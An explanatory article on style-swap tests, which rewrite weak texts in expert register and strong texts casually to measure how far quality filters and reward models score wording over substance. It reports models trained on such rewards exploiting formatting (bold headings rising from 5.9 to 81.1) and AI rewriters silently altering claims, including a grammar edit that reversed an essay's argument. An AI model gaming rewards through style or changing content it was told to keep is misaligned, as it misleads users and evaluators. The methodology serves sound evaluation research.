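# Style-Swap Tests for Classifiers and Rewards Trained on Source Labels

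## How a label for the source becomes a score for quality

A style-swap test checks classifiers that score the quality of text. The tester rewrites weak material in the style of experts and expert material in a casual style, then measures how much the scores depend on wording and how much on substance. The test is needed because grading texts one by one is slow, so developers often train these classifiers on source labels instead. A source label records where a text came from (a journal, a forum, a particular language model) and stands in for a judgement of its quality. A source-trained classifier is trained to predict that label. It outputs the probability that a text came from the better-regarded source, and its users read that probability as a quality score.

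### Filters and rewards

Developers of language models start from web crawls that hold far more text than they want, much of it boilerplate and spam. To select from it, they use a quality filter, which is a classifier that scores web documents, and train only on the documents that score best. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. They took 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a collection of books and OpenWebText (pages that Reddit users had linked to), and 240 million words from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They then trained a logistic regression to distinguish the first three sources from Common Crawl, using short runs of words as features. The labels came only from each document's source, and nobody graded the documents for quality. The classifier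 was right on 91.7% of held-out texts.

The filter from *DataComp-LM* (2024), known as the DCLM filter, uses the same design with different sources. Its training set has 200,000 positive examples and 200,000 random web documents as negatives. Half of the positives are instructions with answers from a dataset called OpenHermes-2.5, and the rest pair a question from the Reddit forum ELI5 ("explain like I'm five") with its top-scoring answer. The ELI5 half includes only questions with at least three comments and a best answer scoring at least five, so human votes helped select this half. But the label is still the source, so a random web page counts as negative however good it is.

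The second case is chatbot training, where a reward, a number attached to each answer, determines which answers training makes more likely. An open recipe called Tülu 3 used GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, to grade candidate answers, which cost about $10,000. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, skipped the grading. They took two small models from the same family, for instance with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and for every prompt marked the larger model's answer as chosen and the smaller model's as rejected. They acknowledged that the smaller model would sometimes write the better answer, but training on these pairs still matched Tülu 3 on a suite of eleven benchmarks.

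Geng and colleagues used a method that builds the reward into the model itself. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, instead trained a separate small classifier to tell expert demonstrations from the model's own answers, and used the logarithm of its output as the reward. In their main experiment, the expert demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, another OpenAI model, rather than from people. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, pretrained a reward model to recognise whether two answers to a prompt came from the same language model, then fitted it to human rankings.

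Cost is the main attraction. Dou and colleagues describe human comparisons as expensive, slow and inconsistent from one annotator to the next. According to *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025), the DCLM developers labelled their web text as low quality wholesale in order to avoid paying for human labels. And the shortcut pays off. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, trained small models on ever stricter selections of web text, and accuracy on school science questions generally rose with strictness. (It dipped at the strictest settings when the curated source was a collection of mathematics pages.)

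Developers now use these scores for more than deciding which pages to keep. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a procedure that drops the lowest-scoring 40% of text within each topic and repeats the best of the remainder up to seven times. With a procedure like this, the order of documents near the top also matters.

### What the ideal classifier learns

Call the curated source HQ and the general one LQ, and write p_HQ(x) and p_LQ(x) for the probability of a text x in each. Suppose the training set draws equally from both. Bayes' rule gives the share of texts like x that came from HQ, and the best possible classifier outputs exactly that share:

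s(x) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x))

A kind of text three times as common in HQ as in LQ scores 0.75. Dividing the score s by 1 − s gives the likelihood ratio p_HQ(x) / p_LQ(x), so ranking documents by score is the same as ranking them by this ratio. Unequal class sizes multiply every ratio by the same constant, so they don't change the ranking. As Nait Saada and colleagues point out, a document can therefore rank high without being typical of HQ if it is unlike anything in LQ.

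Because the formula has no term for quality, the score rises with any feature that is more common in the HQ text than in the LQ text, whether or not that feature relates to quality. A developer chooses the names HQ and LQ in the hope that the first set of text is better than the second.

Gururangan and colleagues ran the replicated GPT-3 filter on 10,000 opinion pieces from American high school newspapers and regressed the score on features of the text. With topic held constant, a first- or second-person pronoun lowered the score by about 5 percentage points, and each doubling of length raised it by about 9. They also scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable. They found no significant difference between the two score distributions, although the sample was big enough to reveal a large one.

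*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* reports that a filter of the DCLM design gave some well-formed texts, many of them resembling news articles, a 0% chance of being high quality, and gave some near-gibberish a 100% chance. This may be because news prose is common in the web set and nearly absent from the positive set, which is made of questions and answers. That explanation is a hypothesis, but it is what the formula would lead us to expect. The examples were hand-picked, so they show that the failure occurs but not how often.

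### Content, style and register

Content quality means how true, well reasoned and informative the claims of a text are, whatever their wording. Style covers all features of wording and layout that can change while the claims stay the same. Register is the part of style that marks a text as expert and formal or as casual. Take a short piece of medical advice in formal register:

> Antibiotic therapy confers no benefit in the common cold, a viral infection, and exposes the patient to adverse effects such as diarrhoea.

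And in casual register:

> Don't bother with antibiotics for a cold. It's a virus, so they won't help, and you might get the runs.

The two passages make the same claims and have the same content quality. A third passage keeps almost the same formal register, but its claims are false and its content quality is much lower: "Antibiotic therapy shortens the common cold, a bacterial infection, and carries no risk of adverse effects." A good judge of quality should give the first two passages about the same score and the third a much lower one.

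With these terms the likelihood ratio splits in two. Treat a text x as content c put into style z. The probability of the text is then the probability of the content times the probability of that style given the content, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log [p_HQ(x) / p_LQ(x)] = log [p_HQ(c) / p_LQ(c)] + log [p_HQ(z | c) / p_LQ(z | c)]

The first term depends on what a text claims, and the second on how much likelier HQ is than LQ to word those claims this way. The second term vanishes only if both sources would word the same claims in the same way, which is unlikely for a journal and a forum. One could also split off style first and then content given style. The order above suits a test that holds content fixed, because the first term cancels when we compare two wordings of the same claims, leaving only the difference due to style.

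The first term contains topic as well as content quality. Gururangan and colleagues found that opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than pieces about food. When they scored essays from an English-language exam, the filter's scores correlated with the examiners' grades at only 0.12 but depended heavily on the exam question. Essays on advertising scored about 67 points higher than essays on the reference question. Topic can also lower a score. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, found that the DCLM filter keeps too little material about programming.

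### Why held-out accuracy cannot separate them

Developers usually check a classifier on texts that they kept out of training but drew from the same sources. A made-up example shows why this check is blind to the difference between content and style. Suppose 90% of the texts in a journal are formal and 90% are sound, against 10% and 10% in a forum, and suppose that within each source the two properties are independent. Compare three classifiers:

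| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out texts | Score for a formal, unsound text | Score for a casual, sound text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses register only | 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Uses soundness only | 90% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Ideal, uses both | 90% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The three classifiers agree on the source for the 82% of texts in the combined pool that are either formal and sound or casual and unsound. They disagree on the other 18%, but half of those texts come from the journal and half from the forum, so none of the three predicts the source better than the others. A larger held-out set would only give a more precise estimate of their 90% accuracy. Even the ideal classifier in the bottom row, with nothing wrong in its training, rates a formal, unsound text the same as a casual, sound one, because formal wording adds log 9 to the log ratio and an unsound claim subtracts log 9.

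Real measurements show a similar gap between telling sources apart and judging quality. On held-out prompts, the classifiers trained by Wiliński and colleagues had an AUC of 0.833 for answers written for adults and 0.910 for answers written for children. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random text from the first source above a random one from the second, so guessing gives 0.5. They then used the scores to pick the best of sixteen answers from a single model. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the pick to a random alternative in 54.1% of decided cases for adults, which is within the range of chance, and in 62.7% for children. They note that the sixteen answers were often very similar. This may account for part of the gap. The classifiers also used ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, as well as topic and length, so the gap does not reflect style alone.

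*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) studies the detection of machine-written Russian, where the labels record whether a human or a machine wrote each text, not how good it is. A baseline that used only the identity of the source reached a median AUC of 1.0, better than a model with 22 style features. But at the fixed decision threshold, the same baseline's median result was to classify every human text from an unseen source as machine-written. A near-perfect AUC, which measures ranking, therefore doesn't guarantee usable decisions on a new source.

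### Register and quality go together in natural text

The confound arises because register and content quality correlate in natural text. People with training in a subject tend to write about it formally, and journals employ editors who correct both the claims and the prose. If both sources had the same mix of formal and casual texts, whatever the claims, register would not help a classifier identify the source.

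The correlation also leads style classifiers to rely on content. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Style or Content?* with parallel translations of the Bible, which let them control how much content the style classes shared. Classifiers trained with little shared content got worse once the content cues were gone, because they had partly learned what the texts were about.

The correlation between register and quality helps with coarse sorting of the web, since a filter that relied on register alone would still remove a lot of junk. But it hurts texts that break the pattern, such as well-informed forum answers. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) found that the scores from several quality filters change when a language model rewrites web pages in the style of Wikipedia.

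The harm is probably greater in a reward, because training pushes a model toward whatever separates the two sources. In a controlled experiment by Geng and colleagues, chosen answers had three bold headings and rejected answers had two, with no other intended difference. The model averaged 5.9 bold headings per answer before training and 81.1 afterwards.

### Three kinds of label

Much of the evidence on style dependence concerns classifiers trained on something other than source labels, and the likelihood-ratio argument does not apply to them without changes.

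The examples discussed so far all use true source labels. They include the GPT-3 and DCLM filters, the pairs of larger and smaller models, and the news classifiers trained to label articles by the site that published them. With these labels, relying on style is part of doing the training task correctly, so even a perfect classifier does it.

Ratings by a language model are the second kind. The best-known example is FineWeb-Edu, a filter for educational web pages. A large language model rates a sample of documents, and a small, fast classifier learns to copy the ratings. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes the same pattern for Turkish. A language model scored about 6,000 documents from 0 to 5, and a mid-sized model trained on those scores matched them exactly 70.7% of the time. A classifier about ninety times faster was then trained on the mid-sized model's keep-or-discard decisions for about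 480,000 documents, and it agreed with that model on 94.4% of new cases. Style can affect the final filter if the original ratings favor certain styles, or if a small classifier relies on stylistic cues because it cannot follow an argument. Neither is inevitable, since a classifier that faithfully copied ratings unaffected by register would also be unaffected by register.

Human preferences are the third kind. Annotators see two answers to a prompt and choose one. The reward model learns a score r for each answer, such that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where the logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A model that fits this data perfectly reproduces the annotators' preferences, including any bias toward confident or well-formatted prose.

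Developers sometimes combine different kinds of filters. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a pipeline that uses the DCLM filter and a second filter, trained partly on texts that a language model had rated for educational value.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the first two kinds, and neither does well. Measured against a language model's keep-or-discard decisions on a natural sample of web pages, the DCLM filter had an AUC of 0.595 and FineWeb-Edu 0.664. DCLM did better on a small set of pages that staff had hand-picked to be tricky, with 0.648 to FineWeb-Edu's 0.517. Against another model's ranking of about 100 documents, the rank correlation was 0.017 for DCLM and 0.371 for FineWeb-Edu. Two of these three tests use language models' opinions as the standard, which may favor a filter that learned from one, and none of them varies register while holding content fixed.

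## The two-way rewriting test and what it measures

The test sorts texts by content quality, weak or strong, and by register, casual or expert. That gives four cells:

| | Casual register | Expert register |
|---|---|---|
| Weak content | Common: a mistaken forum post | Rare: the same post, rewritten formally |
| Strong content | Rare: a sound journal article, rewritten casually | Common: the same article as published |

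Most natural text falls into the two common cells, which held 82% of all texts in the previous section's made-up journal and forum. The tester fills the rare cells by rewriting every original in the other style. Apart from rewriting errors, each copy makes the same claims as its original.

### Why natural texts are not enough

Comparing the average scores of naturally formal and naturally casual texts takes less work than rewriting them, but it can make a classifier that ignores register seem to depend on it strongly. For example, the made-up classifier that uses only soundness gives 0.9 to every sound text and 0.1 to every unsound one. In the combined pool, 82% of the formal texts are sound, compared with 18% of the casual ones, so formal texts average 0.76 and casual texts 0.24.

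In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) produced the same illusion with a real classifier that predicts whether a film review is positive. They drew samples of reviews in which length and positive sentiment were increasingly correlated. The gap in average score between long and short reviews changed sharply from sample to sample, although the classifier stayed the same. When they instead rewrote reviews to change their length, the estimated effect of length stayed near zero.

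Researchers met this problem long before language models. *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* reports a correlation of 0.7 between the prestige of ten management journals and how hard they were to read. But prestigious journals could be harder to read because they discuss more complex issues, an objection recounted by the New Zealand Council for Educational Research (NZCER, 1982). The study therefore rewrote four journal passages in both directions, making one version of each harder than the original and one simpler, with the meaning unchanged. The 32 faculty members who rated them gave the harder versions higher marks for research competence. This design answers the objection, though four passages are thin evidence and the study claims only modest support.

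Another shortcut is to regress the score on length or formality. This would work if the regression also included an accurate measure of content quality and the data had enough texts with rare combinations of style and content quality. Kunievsky and Pertusi (2026) explain in *Content vs. Form* that style features are hard to choose because a long list absorbs some of the content (a longer essay may contain more evidence), while a short list leaves some of the style unmeasured.

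A correlation in the training data also does not prove that a classifier uses it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied classifiers trained on human labels to predict how two sentences relate logically. In the training data, the word "never" was associated with the label "contradiction" at an odds ratio of 2.86. To test whether a classifier relied on such a cue, they first looked at texts that contained the cue but had a different correct label, which correspond to a rare cell here. An excess of errors on these texts could still have another cause, so they then edited the cue out and measured how the prediction changed. The edits confirmed reliance on nine of ten cues for the language model BERT, but only six for RoBERTa, another language model trained on the same data.

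### From sampling to scoring

1. Sample casual and expert texts that address the same questions, so that the two groups do not differ in topic. Have graders judge the content, then keep the casual texts with weak content and the expert texts with strong content.
2. Rewrite each weak casual text in expert register and each strong expert text in casual register. The copies keep all the claims, including the false ones.
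3. Check that the claims survived. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses (2026)*, for example, annotators found the substance intact in 93.1% of 320 rewrites of research ideas.
4. Score originals and copies with the same classifier, without retraining it.
5. Subtract the scores of the two versions of each text, and only then average over texts.

The grading in step 1 has to be independent of the source. Suppose the tester instead labels every journal article strong and every forum post weak. If a tenth of the articles are unsound and a tenth of the posts are sound, the measured content effect shrinks by a fifth. Worse, every other difference between journal and forum, such as topic, now counts as content quality, so a classifier that only recognises the source appears to detect content quality.

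Human graders can mistake clumsy wording for weak thinking, as Kunievsky and Pertusi point out. Having graders check claims one at a time helps, as does using a standard that involves no reading. For *RM-Bench*, a benchmark for reward models, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran unit tests on code and compared mathematical answers with known solutions. For general questions, they had a language model insert factual errors into correct answers, and people then verified both versions. Inserting errors keeps the topic fixed, but the content effect then covers only factual errors and not, say, shallow reasoning.

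Step 4 is simple for a trained classifier, which normally gives the same text the same score every time, but a language model acting as a judge may give different scores. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had six language models review papers submitted to a machine learning conference and rate them from 1 to 10. When the same model reviewed the same paper ten times, its ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for four of the models and 1.24 for the noisiest. With judges like these, the tester should score each version several times.

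Macharla Vasu and colleagues also ran a control. The models they tested had shown almost no preference between wording typical of native speakers and wording typical of non-native speakers, which could have meant that the rewrites were too subtle. So they told three of the models to give weight to linguistic style and repeated the test. These models scored the native version higher 2.2 to 6.8 times as often as the non-native one, so the rewrites were strong enough to expose such a bias. For a source-trained classifier, the equivalent control would be a second classifier trained to detect register alone.

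### The measures, with an example

The scores in this example are invented. They are log-odds, log(s / (1 − s)), where s is the probability the classifier assigns to the expert source. A score of 0 means a probability of one half.

| | Casual register | Expert register |
|---|---|---|
| Weak content | −2.0 | 0.6 |
| Strong content | −0.2 | 2.4 |

The main measures are differences between these cell averages:

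| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Style effect for weak content | 0.6 − (−2.0) | 2.6 |
| Style effect for strong content | 2.4 − (−0.2) | 2.6 |
| Content effect in casual register | −0.2 − (−2.0) | 1.8 |
| Content effect in expert register | 2.4 − 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Interaction (strong minus weak style effect) | 2.6 − 2.6 | 0 |
| Natural gap (strong expert minus weak casual) | 2.4 − (−2.0) | 4.4 |
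| Share of the natural gap due to style | 2.6 / 4.4 | 59% |

Expert wording multiplies the classifier's odds for the expert source by about 13 (e to the power 2.6), and better content by about 6. A tester who saw only the natural gap of 4.4 in log-odds might conclude that the classifier was responding only to content quality.

The share also distinguishes the three made-up classifiers, which held-out accuracy could not do. It is 100% for the one that uses only register, 0% for the one that uses only soundness, and 50% for the ideal one.

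When the interaction is not zero, style's share of the gap depends on whether we measure the style effect on weak or strong content. Suppose the weak expert cell averaged 1.6 instead of 0.6. The style effect would be 3.6 for weak content, or 82% of the gap, and still 2.6 for strong content, or 59%. A reasonable report gives both percentages and their average, 70%.

Kunievsky and Pertusi faced this problem when they divided up a gap of 0.67 points, on a six-point scale, between essays by American school students from richer and poorer families. They attributed 69% of the gap to content, 26% to style and 5% to differences in how graders treated the two groups. Models they had trained on human grades scored the rewritten essays. Their split assumes that the effects of content and style add up, so they checked whether each kind of rewrite moved both groups' scores by the same amount. They also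 give a version without this assumption, which puts all essays into one neutral style and counts the remaining gap as content. But the result then depends on the neutral style chosen, much as the content effect here can depend on the register.

The share also depends on the sample. If the tester picks worse weak texts, the content effect will usually grow and the share will fall, even though the classifier hasn't changed. If the content effect is negative, the share exceeds 100%. The effects in log-odds should therefore always appear beside the share.

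#### Decisions at a threshold

A filter that used the example classifier with a threshold of 0 would keep the weak text in expert style, which scores 0.6, and reject the strong text in casual style, which scores −0.2. No threshold would do the opposite, because any threshold low enough to keep the strong casual text would also keep the weak expert text.

The flip rate is the percentage of texts for which one version passes and the other fails, and it is best to count the two directions separately. Macharla Vasu and colleagues wrote a more confident and a more hesitant version of each of 504 papers. One reviewing model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, accepted 21.0% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the hesitant one. Another, Gemma 3, scored the confident version higher for 52% of papers and lower for 9%. Yet almost none of its decisions flipped, because its average ratings were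 around 7 and the threshold was 4.5. A low flip rate can therefore hide a large style effect that would matter at a stricter threshold.

#### When weak content wins

For the last measure, the tester compares each weak text's expert-style copy with the casual-style copy of a strong text on the same question, and counts how often the weak copy scores higher. In the example, the weak copies lead by 0.8 on average, which is the style effect minus the content effect. If individual scores varied independently and normally around each cell average with a standard deviation of 1, the weak copy would score higher about 71% of the time. If the classifier's scores depended only on content, this would happen rarely.

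RM-Bench is a close published counterpart to this test. Reward models score correct and incorrect answers in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Comparisons within one style measure the content effect. "Hard accuracy" is how often a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one in a more elaborate style, so it is the complement of the rate described here. *Patterning in Practice (2026)* notes that a reward model that relied on substance would do well on both the within-style comparisons and hard accuracy. In 2024, a leading reward model had a hard accuracy of 46.6%, slightly worse than guessing.

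Content effects can be very small. In one of the benchmark's examples, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a copy that named the wrong physical phenomenon. Adding an empty closing phrase to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66.

These results concern models trained on preferences, though, and RM-Bench does not hold content entirely fixed. Its concise answers are summaries. For general questions, they are about 40 tokens (word fragments) long, while the detailed versions are more than 350. Some of the apparent preference for style may therefore be a preference for more information.

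### Why both directions are needed

A tester could halve the work by rewriting only the weak texts. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) rewrote web pages only into Wikipedia's style and counted how many rejected pages then passed. With this design, a tester can detect weak material getting in but not good casual writing being shut out, which may be the greater loss if the aim is to find well-informed forum posts. The strong casual cell is also left empty, so the tester cannot calculate the interaction or how often weak content outscores strong content.

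The effect may also differ between the two directions. Reber and colleagues define one average effect for texts that start with an attribute and another for texts that start without it, and see no reason to expect the two to be equal. In the peer-review experiment, hesitant wording lowered scores below those of the original papers for all six models, but confident wording raised them significantly for only two. A test that only made papers more confident would have missed most of the bias. The size of the edits may explain part of this difference, since the hesitant versions had about nine times as many hedging expressions as the originals, while the confident versions had less than twice as many intensifying ones.

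Rewriting in both directions also reduces the error caused by the rewriting model's own habits. Suppose the model corrects typos in every copy, which adds 0.5 to the copy's score whichever way the register changes. In the worked example, the style effect would then be 3.1 for weak content and 2.1 for strong content. The average would still be 2.6, whereas a one-way test would give 3.1. The comparison between weak expert and strong casual texts would also be unaffected, because both are copies. However, the two-way test would now show an interaction of −1.0 caused entirely by the typo corrections, which is one reason for the double-rewrite correction described later.

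### Log-odds and probabilities

The same change in log-odds produces a smaller change in probability near 0 and 1. A style effect of 2.6 raises a text's log-odds score from −2.0 to 0.6 and its probability from 0.12 to 0.65. The same effect raises a score of 4.0 to 6.6, but the probability rises only from 0.982 to 0.999. A tester working in probabilities would conclude that style barely matters for high-scoring texts. Even in the worked example, where the interaction is zero in log-odds, the style effect in probabilities is 0.53 for weak content and 0.47 for strong content.

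It is best to record the classifier's output before it is converted to a probability, because software may round an extreme probability to exactly 1, which has infinite log-odds. Even with finite log-odds, a handful of extreme texts can dominate the average. A move from 0.9999 to 0.99999 changes the log-odds by 2.3, though few practical decisions depend on it. The flip rate guards against reading too much into such cases, and it is the same for probabilities and log-odds if the threshold is converted too.

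Reward models and some filters output scores that aren't probabilities. The tester can use these raw scores and, to compare models, divide the effects by the standard deviation of the scores, as Reber and colleagues do.

### Uncertainty when rewrites share an original

Testers often make several rewrites of each text to average out the quirks of individual rewrites. Five rewrites of each of 200 texts give 1,000 score differences, but these are not independent, because rewrites of the same text share its topic, claims and original score. Treating them as independent can make the standard error much too small. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives the example of a reading test with many questions about each passage. The standard error was 0.44 when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he allowed for the shared passages.

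For the style effect, the remedy is to average the differences within each original text and then treat each original as one observation. With n originals whose averages have standard deviation d, the standard error is d / √n. If d is 1.5 and n is 200, the standard error is 0.11, and the 95% confidence interval around an effect of 2.6 runs from about 2.4 to 2.8. Dividing by √1,000 instead would make the interval less than half as wide as it should be.

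No such simple formula covers the share of the gap or the rate at which weak content wins, where each text may enter many comparisons, but a bootstrap works for both. The tester draws originals at random with replacement, keeps all versions of each one together, recalculates every measure, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results gives the uncertainty. Kunievsky and Pertusi resample whole essays, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models (2026)* resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases. The software library *evalci (2026)* automates the procedure. If a weak and a strong text answer the same question, or several texts come from one author, the tester should draw the whole group together.

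More rewrites of the same texts soon stop helping, because they reduce only the variation between rewrites, not between texts. In a similar case that Miller works through, using two answers per test question instead of one cut the variance by a third and using four cut it by half, but no number of answers could cut it by more than two thirds. A tester with a fixed budget will therefore usually learn more from more originals than from a fifth or sixth rewrite of each.

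## Producing the rewrites and checking that the content survived

A style effect is meaningful only if the two versions of a text differ in register and nothing else. If the model that writes the expert copy also fixes a mistake, the score may rise because the content improved, and the rise will be wrongly counted as an effect of style. In the worked example above, better content added 1.8 to the log-odds in either register. If the rewriting model turned one weak text in ten into a strong one, the average expert copy of a weak text would score 0.78 instead of 0.6, and the measured style effect for weak content would be 2.78 instead of 2.6. If a classifier ignored register, such repairs would account for its entire measured style effect.

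### What the instruction has to fix

A rewriting instruction specifies the target register and lists what must stay the same: the claims, the order of the argument, the length and the layout. It also has to tell the model to keep any errors, because a model trained to be helpful may correct a false statement or attach a warning to it.

Published instructions differ a lot on these points. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz made their Wikipedia-style copies with Qwen 2.5, an open language model. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) studied language models that judge chatbot answers, and used GPT-4o-mini to make the answers concise, repetitive or sarcastic. Macharla Vasu and colleagues rewrote research papers with Claude Opus 5.

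| | Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz | Feuer and colleagues | Macharla Vasu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | Keep all facts, even inessential ones | Never change the core meaning | Keep everything stated in the original |
| Additions | No new facts or concepts | No general rule | Nothing new |
| Errors | No rule | Do not correct them | No explicit rule, but no changes to claims, results or numbers |
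| Certainty | No rule | No rule | Keep the strength and scope of scientific claims |
| Length | Within 10% | As short as possible for concise copies | About the same |
| Layout | Free to change | Lists become running text in concise copies | Keep the paragraph structure |

Only Feuer and colleagues directly tell the model what to do about errors: "Do not correct factual errors you encounter." They evidently expected it to correct some, but they didn't measure how often it did. They also changed one important fact by hand in each of a separate set of answers, but they didn't then restyle those answers, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the model followed the instruction.

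The Wikipedia-style rules leave a gap here, since a model could keep "all the facts" and still drop a falsehood. They also let the model add headings, so any change in score reflects layout as well as register. For a style-swap test, an instruction along these lines would be safer:

> Rewrite this passage in the register of a journal article. Keep every claim, in the same order and with the same degree of certainty. If a claim is false or an inference is invalid, leave it that way. Do not add definitions, citations, examples, caveats or warnings. Keep the layout, and stay within 10% of the original length.

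Several versions of the instruction are better than one. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) uses five phrasings for each kind of rewriting, so that the results depend less on any one of them.

### Two passages through the swap

Here is a made-up casual passage with weak content:

> Vitamin C stops colds, no question. I've taken it every morning since October and haven't had one all winter. My brother doesn't bother, and he's had two.

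And a sound passage on the same question in expert register:

> Taking vitamin C supplements regularly does not reduce how often people in the general population catch colds, but it shortens colds slightly, by about 8% in adults. Starting supplements after symptoms appear has shown no consistent benefit.

A careless rewrite of the first passage might look like this:

> Regular vitamin C supplementation may help to prevent the common cold, a viral infection of the upper respiratory tract. In a small observational comparison, a subject who took daily supplements from October reported no colds over the winter, whereas an untreated sibling reported two.

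And a careless rewrite of the second:

> Vitamin C won't stop you getting colds, though they might be a bit shorter. And there's no point starting once you're already sniffling.

Both copies read naturally, but the content has leaked in six places:

| Original | Careless copy | Change in content |
|---|---|---|
| "stops colds, no question" | "may help to prevent" | A false certainty became a cautious claim that is harder to fault |
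| (nothing) | "a viral infection of the upper respiratory tract" | The copy gained a correct definition |
| "I've taken it", "My brother" | "a small observational comparison" | An anecdote about two people became a study |
| "in the general population" | (nothing) | The limit on whom the claim covers disappeared |
| "by about 8% in adults" | "might be a bit shorter" | A measured result became a vague possibility |
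| "no consistent benefit" | "no point" | Mixed evidence became a flat no |

Rewriters tend to add hedges, definitions and references to evidence when writing in an expert style, and to drop qualifications when writing in a casual one. As a result, the weak passage seemed better supported after its rewrite, and the strong one seemed cruder. Both changes widen the gap between the expert and casual versions, which inflates the measured style effect. Averaging the two directions cancels the effect of a habit such as fixing typos, but not the effect of these changes in content.

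More careful copies would be:

> Vitamin C unquestionably prevents the common cold. The present author has taken it every morning since October and has had no colds this winter. The author's brother does not take it and has had two.

> Taking vitamin C regularly doesn't reduce the number of colds people in general get, but it makes them slightly shorter, by about 8% for adults. Starting only once you have symptoms hasn't helped consistently.

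The first of these is formal but doesn't sound much like a journal, because experts rarely write "unquestionably". Hedging belongs partly to register and partly to the claim, so the tester has to decide what the model may change. Macharla Vasu and colleagues told the model to change the confidence a writer expresses but not the substantive strength of the claim. That is hard to do, as a sample rewrite of their own paper shows. The original states that a rewrite "should preserve the scientific content", but the confident version states that it "preserves" it, which turns a requirement into a report of success.

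### Content changes in published rewrites

A language model can change an argument even when asked to fix the grammar. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three language models revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons and that "perhaps" America was not ready. Claude Haiku's grammar edit said instead that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reversed the student's reason. It also removed "perhaps" and made the conclusion conditional on better implementation.

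Abdulhai and colleagues compared the models' revisions with the students' own, using sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together). The models' revisions moved further from the first drafts, mostly in the same direction. But the models had also received an expert's feedback on each essay, some of it about substance, and embeddings reflect wording as well as meaning. So these results don't show how often a model would change the content if it were strictly instructed to keep every claim.

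The Wikipedia-style copies published by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz contain smaller slips, despite the rule against new content. A tea drinker had steeped the same tea three times, and the copy adds that this happened "over the course of a single day". It also reports the tea drinker's judgements as what "a user" had described, instead of stating them directly. The copy of a page about a classroom exercise ends with a new sentence recommending it to teachers. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that automatic rewriting produces inaccuracies and treat their figures as approximate.

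Leaks like these can change how we read a result. When Feuer and colleagues had answers made concise, the score from a language model acting as judge fell by 63%. A planted factual error lowered it by only 13%. They take this as evidence that judges care more about style than facts. However, the instruction for concise copies told the model to remove "helpful tips", and in their published example a feature that gave "faster and more accurate answers" in the original gives only "faster answers" in the copy. Some of the 63% may therefore be a fair penalty for missing content. (The scores also come from a language model's judgement and not from a source-trained classifier.)

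### Parallel texts by human experts

Some texts already exist in both registers. The Merck Manuals, a medical reference work, cover each topic once for professionals and once for consumers. Cao, Shui and colleagues (2020), in *Expertise Style Transfer*, matched the two versions by title and section and sampled 1,000 groups of sentences. Three doctors then picked out sentences with the same meaning in different styles, without editing them, and another doctor verified the pairs, which left 675.

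Even these pairs don't match perfectly. One risk is "About 1/1000" in the professional version and "quite small" in the consumer version. The professional text describes prostate cancer as progressing slowly and rarely causing symptoms until it is advanced, but the consumer text omits the slow progression. In another pair, the consumer text adds an explanation of how ruptured cysts let air into the space around the lungs. Cao and colleagues regard such differences in knowledge as part of what separates expert from lay language. If so, a rewrite that completely changes the register must also change some of the content.

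A tester can first run the checks below on the corpus's 675 pairs to see how well careful human writers score, then judge the model's copies against those scores. The pairs can't replace the copies, because they all concern medicine and contain only strong content, since medical experts wrote both versions. They also complicate a strict length rule, since the consumer side has 1,047 sentences and the professional side has 930.

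The expert-lay swap is harder than many other style changes because it requires knowing the field's terminology. *Self-Supervised Knowledge Assimilation for Expert-Layman Text Style Transfer* (2021) gives the example of "renal" and "relating to the kidneys", and notes that a system built for medicine may not work for linguistics. The systems Cao and colleagues tested did slightly worse from lay to expert than from expert to lay, with a style classifier accepting 39.6% of attempts, against 42.5%. Raising the level of expertise takes more context and knowledge. Current language models are far better than those systems, but the asymmetry is still a reason to check the expert copies of weak texts most carefully, because a model that has to add technical terms may also add technical content.

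### Checking the claims

The most direct check is to list the claims in the original and in the copy, then mark each one as kept, missing, added or changed in strength. Both lists should include the reasoning, for example "the writer infers from two people's winters that vitamin C works". Otherwise the check could miss a copy that keeps every fact but fixes a weak argument. Different people, or separate runs of a model, should make the two lists so that one doesn't influence the other.

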